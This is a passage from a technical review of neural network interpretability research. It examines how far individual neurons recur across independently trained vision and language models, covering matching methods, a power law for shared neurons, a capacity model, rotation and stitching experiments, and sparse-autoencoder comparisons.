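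Ainsworth and colleagues found that reordering greatly reduced the barrier on every set of images they tried. But the random-network experiment undermines the inference that if the barrier falls with width, neurons must match better in wider networks.

Brown and colleagues' finding that training lowered permutation correlation at all but the narrowest widths is just as hard to reconcile with a simple account of convergence. The infinite-width argument applies best to untrained networks, whose neurons are independent draws from one distribution. A wide untrained network layer has many random candidate matches for each neuron in the other network, and some will be close by chance. Training can then move the two networks' neurons away from that distribution in different ways.

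Barriers show the opposite pattern. In fully connected networks, Ainsworth and colleagues could not find a low-barrier reordering early in training, and low barriers appeared only gradually. This may be partly a failure of their search, since they mention a concurrent study that connected networks at initialisation using a reordering found at the end of training. Still, if untrained neurons match better on average but untrained networks are harder to connect, the barrier is a poor measure of the average match.

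This experiment is limited because it covers only one architecture and a layer average can hide changes in individual neurons. The average could stay constant while a small group of excellent matches grows, shrinks or stays the same as a share of the layer. Detecting such a group requires counting pairs.

### Counting shared neurons from 80 million to 30 billion parameters

The method for counting common neurons comes from *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), by Dravid, Gandelsman, Efros and Shocher. They looked for these neurons in eight vision models, five that analyse images and three that generate them. The models differed in design and training, and some had learned without labels. Because a generator takes random noise as input rather than a picture, they compared each generator with the other models on images it had produced. They correlated activations across 1,600 such images and all positions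 in them, and kept pairs in which each neuron was among the other's five nearest neighbours. They then kept the generator's neurons that had a partner in every analysing model.

Grouping near-duplicates typically left about 50 concepts, including object outlines, body parts and colours. The study showed that some neurons recur even across very different models, but it did not measure how their number depends on model size. It also illustrated a weakness of correlation. A pair of neurons that seemed to detect dogs' tongues was active where a tongue would usually be, even in a picture where the tongue was not visible.

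In 2026, Dravid and colleagues used this method to measure how correspondence changes with scale, under a stricter rule that two neurons match only if each is the other's single nearest neighbour. They paired language models of similar size from different families, from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and compared them on roughly 10 million tokens. In vision, they paired image generators with image-analysis models of 80 million to 5 billion parameters, using 50,000 generated images. They chose generators that make an image in one step because the original method had failed on diffusion models, which usually take many.

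They then fitted a power law,

R = c·N^a,

where R is the number of shared neurons, N the average number of neurons in the paired models, and c and a are constants. The exponent a was between about 0.5 and 0.7 in both language and vision. With a = 0.6, ten times as many neurons give 10^0.6, or about four times, as many matches. The shared fraction falls to about 40% of its former value. The language models range from about 40,000 neurons to 2 million, a factor of 50. Over that range the same exponent gives ten times as many matches and a fifth of the original fraction.

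The share of universal neurons also fell from 4.16% in GPT-2 small to about 1.3% in GPT-2 medium, although in that comparison the absolute number fell too.

The fits have R² around 0.99, but each curve has only three to six points, and with so few, a steadily rising count will often look nearly straight on logarithmic axes. The two largest sizes on the longer vision curves also use a different family of generators, which could account for part of the slope. The sublinear trend is more secure than any particular exponent. It appeared in several combinations of families, and it persisted when Dravid and colleagues counted only neurons shared by three families, or accepted pairs among each other's k nearest neighbours. One exception was DINOv3, a vision model whose counts did not rise steadily with size. Its training constrains intermediate layers to keep statistics from earlier in training,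 and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how features are arranged across neurons.

### What the null tests rule out

The nearest-neighbour rule sets no minimum correlation, so it could produce many matches by chance. Suppose the similarities between neurons in two models of N neurons each were independent random numbers. A pair would match only if its similarity were higher than that of the 2N − 2 other pairs that include either neuron, which has probability 1/(2N − 1). With N² possible pairs, we would expect about N/2 matches, so the number of matches would grow in proportion to model size even if no neurons corresponded.

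In Dravid and colleagues' tests with untrained models and with shuffled inputs, described earlier, the counts were far below N/2 and did not rise systematically with model size. The counts were probably low because chance similarities are not independent. A few neurons can be the nearest neighbour of many others, but each of those few can be in only one mutual pair.

These tests make it unlikely that the growth comes only from the larger pool of candidates. But neither test includes a rotation baseline, so they do not show how much of the similarity is specific to the neuron axes. Weak pairs also count as much as strong ones, so the power law does not show how the number of near-identical neurons grows. Counting the pairs above several minimum correlations would show this.

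### A model of why the fraction shrinks

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a model in which features compete for clean representation. A network has N neurons and more than N features, ranked by importance. The feature of rank r has importance

w_r ∝ r^(−β), with β > 1,

so a larger β means that importance is more concentrated in the top features. Each feature also has an isolation score s_r, which is the variance ratio s from the earlier correlation formula, taken for the feature's most dedicated neuron. The network chooses the scores to

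maximise Σ w_r log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN,

where κ is a constant.

The logarithm comes from treating the neuron as a noisy reading of its feature. If the feature has variance 1, the noise has variance 1/s, and both follow bell curves, then the feature's remaining variance after the reading is 1/(1 + s). The information gained is therefore ½ log(1 + s), so raising s from 0 to 1 adds as much information as raising it from 1 to 3. The budget comes from assuming that the total variance of N neurons is at most proportional to N, and that each neuron has a fixed minimum amount of noise.

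The solution takes three steps.

1. At the best allocation, a little extra isolation must be worth the same for every feature that receives any. The value of extra isolation is w_r/(1 + s_r), so 1 + s_r has to be proportional to r^(−β). If r₀ is the rank at which isolation reaches zero, then s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features above that rank in importance, and zero for the rest.
2. Adding up these scores, with rank treated as a continuous quantity, gives a total that grows as r₀^β. Setting it equal to κN makes r₀ proportional to N^(1/β).
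3. A feature produces a match if its score is at least some fixed threshold τ. This holds up to rank r₀/(1 + τ)^(1/β), so the number of matches is also proportional to N^(1/β).

For β = 2 and κ = 1, the total is exactly (r₀ − 1)², so r₀ = 1 + √N. At a threshold of τ = 3, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.75 between the matched neurons, a network of 10,000 neurons has about 50 matches and a network of a million has about 500. The fraction falls from 0.5% to 0.05% because most of the extra capacity makes the top features purer, and only a little brings new features over the threshold.

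The exponent depends only on β. Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 require a β of about 2 to 1.4, but Dravid and colleagues do not measure β independently. The observed slope can therefore be used to infer β if the model is assumed, but not to test the model.

The result also assumes that isolation can grow without limit. With β = 2 in a large network, the most important feature takes about 60% of the budget. Since the budget represents the total variance of all the neurons, a single neuron would have to carry more than half of that variance. If each neuron's isolation had a fixed ceiling, the top features would reach it, and the rest of the budget would go to less important features. The number of matches would then eventually grow in proportion to N, and the shared fraction would stop shrinking. Shared neurons do become more selective in larger networks, as the model predicts, but selectivity could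 increase and then level off.

The logarithm is just as important. Suppose a neuron's value were instead the share of its feature's variance that it explains, s/(1 + s). The same steps then give 1 + s_r = (r₀/r)^(β/2). For β below 2, the total isolation grows in proportion to r₀, so the number of matches grows in proportion to N. The same features and budget would then produce a constant shared fraction, only because making an already clean neuron purer would add less value than it does under the logarithm.

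Applying the model to matching also requires assuming that different networks rank features in roughly the same way and mix the less important features in unrelated ways, so that only the isolated features produce similar neurons. The model also simplifies the threshold by requiring τ > 1, which means a correlation above 0.5, while matched pairs in the experiment can have any correlation.

Dravid and colleagues tested the model on artificial activations for 1,024 to 131,072 neurons, and the nearest-neighbour rule recovered the predicted exponents. Because they built the predicted isolation scores into those activations, the simulation supports the step from isolated features to matched neurons but does not test whether training produces those scores.

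### Width, depth and parameter count

"Larger" means different things in these studies. Brown and colleagues changed only the width of a 20-layer network. The language models that Dravid and colleagues compared generally grow in both width and depth. For example, GPT-2 medium has twice as many layers as GPT-2 small, and each layer is a third wider. Their power law uses the total number of neurons, so it does not separate the effect of width from that of depth.

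Parameter count grows faster than neuron count because each neuron in a wider model has more weights. From the smallest language models to the largest, parameters increase about 300-fold and neurons about 50-fold. An exponent of 0.6 for neurons therefore corresponds to roughly 0.4 for parameters, so ten times as many parameters would bring only about two and a half times as many matches.

In VGG networks with 11 to 19 layers, Jordan and colleagues found that the loss barrier rose with depth, but was roughly flat once they corrected the shrinking activations. Depth therefore harmed blending mainly through the accumulated loss of variance, so the rising barrier is weak evidence that neurons in deeper networks correspond less.

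No comparable experiment isolates the effect of depth on the number of shared neurons. Dravid and colleagues found shared neurons at many depths, with no consistent pattern across model sizes, so no single group of layers accounts for the trend. Training two families of models at several widths with the number of layers fixed, and then at several depths with the width fixed, would show whether added width or added depth lowers the proportion of shared neurons.

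### How the two studies fit together

Untrained networks usually have higher permutation correlations than trained ones but almost no mutual nearest neighbours, and the same networks can show both results.

Suppose every neuron in untrained network A correlates at 0.65 with one particular neuron in network B and at 0.60 with all the others. Any one-to-one matching of a wide layer then averages about 0.60. But all the neurons in A have the same nearest neighbour in B, and that neuron has only one nearest neighbour in A, so there is a single mutual pair. Now suppose that in two trained networks, a tenth of the neurons have a partner at 0.9 and the rest are matched at 0.3. Training has then lowered the average to 0.36 but created specific matches, because the tenth with close partners can all form mutual pairs.

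The findings about size are compatible for a similar reason. The fraction of closely matched neurons can fall while permutation correlation, which is an average over all the neurons, barely changes. Suppose 10% of the neurons in a layer match at 0.9 and the rest at 0.35, for an average of 0.405. If only 4% match at 0.9 in a wider version, but the others match at 0.385, perhaps because each has more possible partners, the average is 0.406.

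Nobody has yet applied both measures to the same networks. The two studies used different architectures. Brown and colleagues compared copies of a network that differed only in their seeds, while Dravid and colleagues compared networks from different families and searched all layers at once. Publishing the full distribution of correlations for the widened ResNets, instead of only the constant average, would show whether it includes a small group of close matches.

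## Why do some neurons recur while others do not?

Neurons seem to recur when a single feature dominates them, and training tends to give the most useful features a neuron of their own. It is harder to establish what happens in the other neurons. There are three main explanations for why a neuron in one network might have no partner in another:

- The networks share features but place them on different axes. In the earlier 45-degree example, no neuron has a good partner although both layers contain the same two features.
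- Both networks have more features than neurons, so superposition forces them to mix features, and each training run mixes them differently.
- The networks learned different features, so nothing in the other network corresponds to what the neuron responds to.

Two tests can help tell whether an unmatched neuron's feature is missing from the other network or spread across several of its neurons. One is to predict the neuron with a linear map from the other network's layer. The other is to separate the mixed features in each layer, usually with sparse autoencoders, and then match the separated features one to one.

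| Explanation | Can a linear map predict the neuron? | Does separating the features reveal a match? |
|---|---|---|
| Different axes | yes | yes |
| Different mixtures in superposition | only partly | yes |
| Different features | no | no |

All three explanations could be true of different neurons in the same layer, or of different parts of one neuron's activity.

### Can later layers undo a rotation?

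If a network's axes were arbitrary, we could rotate one of its layers and the later layers could learn to compensate. Brown and colleagues tried this on Myrtle-CNN, a small image classifier they trained to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

1. They multiplied the first layer's weighted sums by a random rotation matrix, before ReLU.
2. They froze that layer and retrained all the later ones on the same images.
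3. They rotated the second layer's sums, froze the first two layers, retrained the rest, and continued in this way through the network.

Retraining could not undo the rotations. The error rose significantly, and it rose further as more layers were rotated and frozen. Rotating and freezing only one layer at a time also hurt performance, especially in deeper layers.

For comparison, Brown and colleagues gave the frozen layers random, untrained weights. This raised the error about as much as the rotation did, which is surprising because rotating a trained layer's output before ReLU loses no information and preserves all lengths and angles. The rotation changes only the directions along which ReLU cuts off negative values, so much of the benefit of training these layers must lie in the choice of those directions.

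The first few layers tolerated rotation better than the later ones. This fits the earlier finding that a random rotation hardly lowers the matching score of some early layers.

The test shows that some sets of axes don't work, but not that only one set does. A random rotation samples from all possible axes, and nearly all of those could be bad even if many trained sets are equally good. Brown and colleagues also conclude that the axes matter, but that networks trained from different seeds reach the same accuracy with different ones.

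### Turning the axes gradually

Khosla and Williams asked instead whether the axes of two trained networks are more similar than chance would produce, using the soft matching score mentioned earlier.

Suppose layer A has N_A neurons and layer B has N_B. Each A neuron has a weight of 1/N_A to distribute among the B neurons, and each B neuron must receive a total of 1/N_B. If Pᵢⱼ is the weight that goes from Aᵢ to Bⱼ and rᵢⱼ is their correlation, the similarity score is

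s = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ.

For example, let A have two neurons and B three, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Each A neuron distributes a total weight of 1/2, and each B neuron receives 1/3. The best plan sends 1/3 from A1 to B1, 1/3 from A2 to B3, and 1/6 from each A neuron to B2. The score is 0.9/3 + 0.6/6 + 0.5/6 + 0.8/3 = 0.75.

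The soft matching distance replaces each correlation with the squared distance between two activation vectors, minimises the weighted sum and takes the square root. It is a metric, so the distance between two layers is the same in both directions and never exceeds the sum of their distances to a third layer.

Khosla and Williams rotated a layer's axes gradually by applying a fractional power, Q^α, of a random rotation Q. At α = 0 the layer keeps its own axes, at α = 1 it has random ones, and values in between rotate it partway. As α increased, the score fell between copies trained from different seeds, as reported earlier. It also fell between a ResNet20 and a VGG16, and between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Networks can therefore share axes without having the same design or exactly the same training images.

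This is compatible with Brown and colleagues' view that there is no unique set of axes. Suppose that in two layers of 100 neurons, 20 neurons have a partner with a score of 0.9 and the other 80 reach only 0.25, about what random axes would give. The average is 0.38. A full rotation destroys the 20 good pairs and lowers the average to about 0.25. The score falls by a third, even though four fifths of the neurons never had a real partner. Slight agreement across all the neurons could produce the same curve. A falling score shows that the axes are related, but judging how closely requires looking at the size of the score and how it is distributed over the neurons.

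### What universal neurons have in common

Gurnee and colleagues compared universal neurons, meaning those that recur across language models, with the other neurons in the same layers of GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. Universal neurons typically had large weights and a strongly negative bias. The bias kept their weighted sums below zero for most tokens, so they were rarely active, but the sums were occasionally very high.

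Two statistics describe this pattern. Skew measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis measures how much of its spread comes from rare extreme values. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. The universal neurons had high values of both, while the other neurons usually had values close to those of a bell curve.

We would expect the activations of a neuron that adds up many unrelated features to follow a bell curve. Suppose a feature is present in 1% of tokens and always contributes the same amount. A neuron that carries only this feature has a skew of about 10 and a kurtosis of about 98. A neuron that adds up 100 such features, occurring independently, has a skew of about 1 and a kurtosis of about 4. The statistics of the non-universal neurons are therefore consistent with superposition, but they do not prove it, because a sum of many small influences of any kind tends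 towards a bell curve.

The large weights of universal neurons suggest that these neurons are useful. The models were trained with weight decay, which keeps shrinking every weight, so weights stay large only if they help reduce the loss.

Some of this profile may come from how universal neurons are defined. As explained earlier, subtracting the random-mixture baseline excludes some genuine matches, and this may happen most often with neurons that are active on most tokens.

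### Selectivity and model size

Dravid and colleagues also found that recurring neurons are more selective, though they did not subtract a baseline of random mixtures. In language models, they measured selectivity by a neuron's effect on the output. An active neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, and each token has a direction that raises its probability. They calculated the cosine between the neuron's direction and every token's direction, then the kurtosis of those cosines. High kurtosis means that the neuron strongly promotes or suppresses a few tokens and has little effect on the rest.

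In the Pythia models, the average selectivity of neurons with a partner in OPT increased with model size. For the other neurons, it decreased slightly and stayed near the value for a normal distribution. The capacity model predicts this separation.

For vision models, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most strongly activated a neuron and asked whether the images shared a single visual feature. As OpenCLIP models grew, GPT-5.4 found a shared feature for a rising share of the matched neurons and a falling share of the unmatched ones. Dravid and colleagues treat both measures as rough proxies that are better for comparing groups than for judging single neurons.

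Matched neurons were also more specialised in larger models. Dravid and colleagues collected the 20 text passages that most activated each matched Pythia neuron and sorted them into five categories. In larger models, more of these passages were code or mathematics and fewer were general prose or conversation. More exposure to code cannot explain the shift, because all the Pythia models trained on the same mixture and amount of text. For unmatched neurons, the mix of categories changed little with model size.

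One matched neuron in a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model responds to JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues used it to pick JavaScript out of CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions in several programming languages. They ranked the functions by how strongly they activated the neuron and kept the highest-ranked ones until they had 16 million tokens, the amount of JavaScript in the collection. They did the same with an unmatched neuron that also responds to JavaScript. Then they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model on each selection and tested how well it predicted new JavaScript.

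The table gives the results. F1 combines the share of the selection that is JavaScript with the share of all JavaScript that is in the selection. A perfect score is 1. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Selection | F1 | Perplexity on JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Unmatched neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
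| Matched neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| All the JavaScript | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The matched neuron found almost all the JavaScript, while the unmatched neuron barely beat a random selection. The gap is much smaller in perplexity, where the unmatched neuron achieved about 60% of the improvement from a random selection to a perfect one. Little of the code it selected was JavaScript, but it seems to have picked code that resembles JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues' examples show it responding to web-programming syntax and related languages, which is a coherent category but broader than one language. The experiment compared only one neuron of each kind, so it illustrates the difference but does not measure how large it usually is.

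### Do interpretable neurons have closer counterparts?

Zhou and Klindt (2026) tested this link across many neurons in *Complete or Sparse*. They gave each neuron an automatic interpretability score, which estimates how well a person who had seen examples could recognise new inputs that activate it. They then found the neuron's strongest correlation, positive or negative, with any neuron in another network.

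Four vision models (VGG-19, ResNet-50, a vision transformer and a small DINOv2 model) were compared in pairs, in both directions. In all twelve comparisons, the more interpretable neurons tended to have better matches. GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama showed the same pattern more weakly. This may be partly because their inputs were single words, the 100,000 most frequent in Wikipedia, which cannot reveal the function of neurons that depend on the surrounding text.

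In vision models, neurons that follow broad properties such as brightness could produce part of the link between interpretability and matching, because they are easy to interpret and easy to match. A baseline of random mixtures would help rule this out.

Zhou and Klindt also compared neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects, of two macaques that had viewed the same 3,200 images. The correlation between interpretability and best match was 0.158 (p = 0.099) for the 110 neurons of one macaque and 0.135 (p = 0.312) for the 58 neurons of the other. Neither is significant at the usual 5% level, and the data are compatible with both no link and a moderate one. The two correlations are nearly equal, and the p-values differ mainly because the second comes from about half as many neurons, although Zhou and Klindt suggest that the second result is weaker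 because the animals contributed different numbers of candidate neurons. With 110 neurons, a correlation of 0.135 would give a p-value of about 0.16.

### Why would a network give a feature its own neuron?

Optimal performance may determine the overall geometry of a layer without determining what each neuron does. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) shows that, for a large family of problems, optimality strongly constrains the pattern of similarities between a layer's responses to different inputs. It also examines what else must hold for single neurons to be the same in every optimal network.

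Zhou and Klindt prove that one set of conditions is sufficient for every neuron to recur. The network has exactly as many neurons as there are underlying features, and features and activations are never negative. Each neuron's variance is fixed, and among the networks that classify best, training selects the one with the lowest average squared activation. The proof also assumes a particular kind of sparse data in which an input's class determines how its features are distributed. Under these conditions, each neuron equals one feature times a positive constant, so two such networks can differ only in the order and scale of their neurons.

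As a simplified case, let f₁ and f₂ be independent, non-negative features with mean 1 and variance 1, and let every neuron also have variance 1. A neuron's average squared activation is its variance plus its squared mean.

| Neuron | Mean | Average squared activation | Ever negative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 2 | no |
| (f₁ + f₂)/√2 | 1.41 | 3 | no |
| (f₁ − f₂)/√2 | 0 | 1 | yes |

Adding features together in one neuron raises its mean activation, which incurs a higher penalty than representing them in separate neurons. Subtracting one feature from another would incur the lowest penalty, but a neuron whose activation can't go below zero can't represent the difference. Of the remaining options, a neuron that represents a single feature has the lowest penalty.

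In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, every trained network recovered the features almost perfectly up to a linear map. Only networks with ReLU outputs and sparse, non-negative features had a separate neuron for each feature. In the others, neurons remained mixtures of features. The "different axes" explanation alone accounts for these mixtures, and it holds when nothing discourages mixing.

The condition on the number of neurons is the hardest to meet in a large model. Zhou and Klindt prove that when there are fewer neurons than the task has relevant dimensions, the best network generally distorts the features nonlinearly. Their guarantee of single-feature neurons then no longer applies.

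### Kinks that a linear map cannot remove

*Contravariance Theory* also predicts that single neurons will align, and does not require equal numbers of neurons and features. It considers two ReLU networks whose weighted sums in two successive layers are related by a linear map plus a constant. ReLU creates a kink wherever a neuron's sum crosses zero. If the next layer uses that neuron, its sums also have the kink. A linear map can neither remove nor create a kink, so the other network must have a neuron with a kink in the same place. That neuron's sum must then be a multiple of the first neuron's sum.

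Only neurons that the network uses for the task have to match. If a layer of width d needs at least m such neurons to reach a given loss, then a fraction of at least m/d of its neurons have a partner. For example, if a layer of 1,000 neurons needs at least 300 of them, at least 30% must match. The theory allows partial correspondence, and it fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that universal neurons have large weights. However, m is hard to determine for a real task, and the linear relation between real networks is only approximate. A version of the theorem for approximate relations guarantees fewer matches as the error grows.

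A further theorem explains why the layers should be linearly related. If two networks have no redundant neurons and their final layers agree up to a linear map, then their earlier layers also agree up to a linear map, except for a negligible set of possible weights. *Contravariance Theory* says it is still untested whether real networks have no redundant neurons and whether training avoids the exceptional weights.

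Measurements on copies of an AlexNet-like network support part of this account. The copies' activations are close to linearly related before each ReLU, much less so after it, and more closely again once the next layer's weights are applied. *Contravariance Theory* interprets the drop after ReLU as a sign that the task uses the nonlinearities. But the drop also suggests that many neurons do not match. If every neuron's pre-ReLU value were a positive multiple of its partner's, ReLU would keep the two in proportion and there would be no drop. Some partners may have opposite signs, which the theorem allows, and ReLU then keeps the part of the signal in one network that it removes in the other.

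In transformers, the theory predicts aligned axes for the MLP neurons but not for the residual stream. Yet *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that similar response patterns recur along individual residual-stream coordinates in independently trained language models. The effect is subtler than in vision networks. The MLP neurons may pass their axes on to the residual stream, a possibility the paper suggests investigating in future work.

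Its test measures whether a coordinate carries more relevant information than a random direction does, so a coordinate that carries several features can still pass. Longon and colleagues raise the possibility that neurons in different networks might also converge on similar mixtures of features. A neuron can therefore recur even if it represents several features, and superposition prevents a match only if the mixtures differ between networks.

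### Separating the features before matching

Longon and colleagues tested the superposition explanation by training a sparse autoencoder on each network and matching the latents instead of the neurons. They began with the toy networks described earlier, which compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Each autoencoder had 64 latents, which matched the true features better than the neurons did.

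In toy networks with 16 or 32 neurons, the soft matching score between two seeds was much higher for latents than for neurons. The latent score approached 1 with 32 neurons, where both networks represented nearly all the features, but fell with 8 neurons. Longon and colleagues suspect it fell because the two 8-neuron networks had fewer features in common. If so, superposition explains most of the mismatch between neurons in the larger toy networks, while differences in features explain more of it in the smallest.

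Longon and colleagues then compared two copies of ResNet50 and two copies of a vision transformer, all trained on ImageNet. In the transformer, separating the features raised the score in a middle layer and raised it more in a deep layer. In ResNet50, it raised the score in the deep layer but lowered it in the middle one. They suggest that the middle layer's features were already fairly separate, so the autoencoders' errors outweighed the benefit of separating them further. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. An independent measure of superposition in each layer would make it testable.

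Higher scores suggest that the networks share features that single neurons do not reveal. They do not show that superposition hid those features, because a method that finds feature directions would also undo a simple change of axes. This is a particular problem for the transformer, where Longon and colleagues used the output of the MLP blocks. That output mixes all the MLP neurons after the nonlinearity, so there was little reason to expect its axes to match across networks. The deep layer of ResNet50 is a better test because ReLU acts directly on the channels they compared.

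Longon and colleagues' regression experiment separates the two explanations better. If networks differed only in their axes, weighted sums of one network's neurons would predict the other's neurons perfectly, and an autoencoder's latents could not improve on that. They found that latents generally predicted the other network's neurons better than neurons did, as superposition would imply. The result is not conclusive, because the latents outnumber the neurons and offer more ways to fit the data. Predicting latents from latents usually worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons, which they attribute to the errors of the two autoencoders adding up. They also acknowledge that an autoencoder may construct new features instead of recovering the network's own.

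### Autoencoders disagree about the same network

That concern is serious, because two autoencoders trained on the same network can give different results. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same data in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed.

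Each latent has one set of weights for detecting its feature and another for writing it back. Paulo and Belrose matched the latents one to one using each set separately. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this measure, 42% of the latents were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 latents trained on a layer of the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When nine autoencoders were compared, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still appeared in none of the others.

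The overlap was higher for autoencoders that had fewer latents, trained for longer, or used an L1 penalty instead of the newer TopK rule, which keeps only a fixed number of latents active at a time. Longon and colleagues used TopK.

If two autoencoders trained on the same activations learn mostly different latents, an unmatched latent between networks is weak evidence that the networks learned different features. This mismatch also lowers the scores that Longon and colleagues could obtain, so their gains may understate how much the networks share. Training two autoencoders on one network and matching their latents in the same way would give a realistic upper limit for comparisons between two networks.

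Paulo and Belrose conclude that autoencoders usefully divide up a network's activity but do not give a complete list of the features it truly uses. This complicates the explanations at the start of this section, because if there is no single correct list of features, there may be no definite answer to whether two networks have the same features in different mixtures or have different features.

Shared latents were easier to interpret on average, but some interpretable latents had no match in the other autoencoder. For example, one latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An automatic test rated this explanation of the latent highly, but the latent's assigned partner had an unrelated function.

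Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement in GPT-2, where the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They used half as many latents as Paulo and Belrose did for Pythia and compared only the directions that the latents write, which is a looser criterion. They also removed latents to measure the effect, taking out four unstable ones for every stable one because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage to the reconstruction of the activations and to the model's predictions. The unstable latents more often responded to surface details, such as fragments of words. As with the neurons in GPT-2, the units that recur seem to matter more to the model.

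*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders on Google's Gemma 3 4B. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce what an MLP layer computes from its input. In most of the settings tested, more than half of the features that recurred across seeds were the model's own neurons. A transcoder with a million features had only about 22,000 stable ones, close to the 20,480 features that the layer's neurons provide if positive and negative activations count separately.

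The neuron axes are therefore special within this layer, even for a method that can choose other axes. However, all the transcoders were trained on the same model, so the result doesn't show that a second, independently trained Gemma would have the same neurons. Researchers could train more such models and check whether the neurons that transcoders keep finding are also the ones that recur across models.

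## How much of a network's computation survives when its neurons may only be reordered?

The answer depends on what counts as computation. In one small image classifier, the best reordering of one copy's neurons predicts about half of the variance in another copy's first layer. Yet that other copy can use the reordered layer and keep at least 88% of its accuracy above chance. "The fraction of computation preserved" therefore has no single meaning, and researchers have used at least four measures:

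- Predicted variance compares the activity of paired neurons. If a neuron and its partner have correlation r, a rescaled copy of the partner predicts r² of the neuron's variance. A correlation of 0.5 gives 25%, and 0.9 gives 81%.
- Stitching accuracy compares usable information. One network's layer feeds the other network's later layers through a map that may reorder neurons but not mix them, and researchers record how accurate the combined network is.
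- The loss barrier compares weights. Researchers reorder one network's neurons, average the two networks' weights and measure how much the loss rises.
- Ablation measures importance. Researchers set the matched neurons to zero and measure how much the network's output changes.

Each measure can mislead in both directions.

| Measure | Why a high score may overstate the correspondence | Why a low score may understate it |
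|---|---|---|
| Predicted variance | The shared variance may be irrelevant to the task | Later layers may use only the shared part |
| Stitching accuracy | The search may fit the map to the task instead of finding similar neurons | The search may miss a good ordering |
| Loss barrier | Wide networks tolerate unmatched weights as noise | Averaging can shrink the activations of well-matched neurons |
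| Ablation | Removing early or large-weight neurons may do damage whether or not they have partners | Other neurons may do the same job |

The share of variance predicted depends on whether partners are rescaled and how neurons are weighted. At the typical correlation of 0.4 that Jordan and colleagues reported, a rescaled partner leaves 84% of a neuron's variance unexplained. An unscaled partner with the same variance has a squared error of 2(1 − r), or 120% of the variance, which is worse than always guessing the neuron's mean. If a neuron with variance 9 has a partner correlated with it at 0.9, and a neuron with variance 1 has one correlated at 0.1, the predicted share is 41% when the two neurons count equally and 73% when they are weighted by variance.

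### Alignment error in four pairs of models

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) compared how well different kinds of map align two independently trained models. It used two copies of Pythia-160M, two pairs of masked autoencoders (networks trained to fill in hidden parts of their input) and two copies of the image classifier ResNet-18. One autoencoder pair combined models of different sizes.

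For each pair, they found the best permutation, the best rotation (with one overall scaling factor) and the best linear map. They also tried running independent component analysis (ICA) on each network separately. ICA looks for the axes along which a network's activations vary most independently, which leaves only the order and signs of the axes to be matched.

The errors in the table are average distances between the mapped and actual activation vectors, divided by the largest distance between any two activation vectors. The last column gives the ratio between the squared permutation and linear errors.

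| Pair | Permutation | ICA | Rotation | Linear map | Squared error, permutation ÷ linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 2.8 |
| Masked autoencoders, one pair | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 30 |
| Masked autoencoders, other pair | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 21 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 4.8 |

The share of variance that reordering preserves depends on both the error and how far the activation vectors typically lie from their mean, so an error of 0.219 does not mean that 78% is preserved. In Pythia, a permutation explains about 23% of the variance if that distance is 0.25 diameters and about 70% if it is 0.4. The ratio in the last column avoids this problem because the diameter cancels out. A permutation leaves roughly three times as much variance unexplained as a linear map does in Pythia, and 20 to 30 times as much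 in the autoencoders. These ratios are approximate because the errors are averages of distances, not of squared distances.

The choice of layer also matters. For GPT-style models, the theory that Nelson and colleagues set out to test concerns the last layer before the output, which is part of the residual stream. If the Pythia figures come from that layer, they are weak evidence about MLP neurons, because the architecture gives the residual stream no preferred axes. The ResNet-18 row is probably the fairest test, because its label suggests that it covers the layer that feeds the final classifier, where ReLU has acted on each channel. Reordering has its largest error in that row.

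Running ICA on each network separately closed between 25% and 59% of the gap between permutation and rotation, so the ICA axes matched across networks better than the neurons' own axes did. Both networks therefore contain part of what a permutation loses, along axes that ICA can find without comparing the networks.

Nelson and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, two optimally trained networks have nearly the same layer up to a rotation. The error is at most c√(2L + L²) diameters, where the later layers stretch or compress small distances by at most a factor of 1 + L. In three dimensions, c is about 18.8, so the bound falls below one diameter only if L is below about 0.0014, a change in distance of at most 0.14%. The theorem gives a reason to expect rotations, but it does not predict errors as small as those in the table.

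### Stitching through a permutation

In 2021, Csiszárik and colleagues wrote that permutation matrices could not match two networks' layers, citing Wang and colleagues without testing the claim themselves. Godfrey and colleagues tested it a year later. They trained copies of Myrtle-CNN on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, to about 91.3% accuracy, and stitched 32 pairs together at each ReLU layer. The connecting map could only reorder the channels and multiply each by a positive number.

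The search for a good ordering temporarily let each channel divide its weight among several partners, with every row and column of the resulting map adding up to 1. This map was trained to lower the classification loss while both networks stayed fixed.

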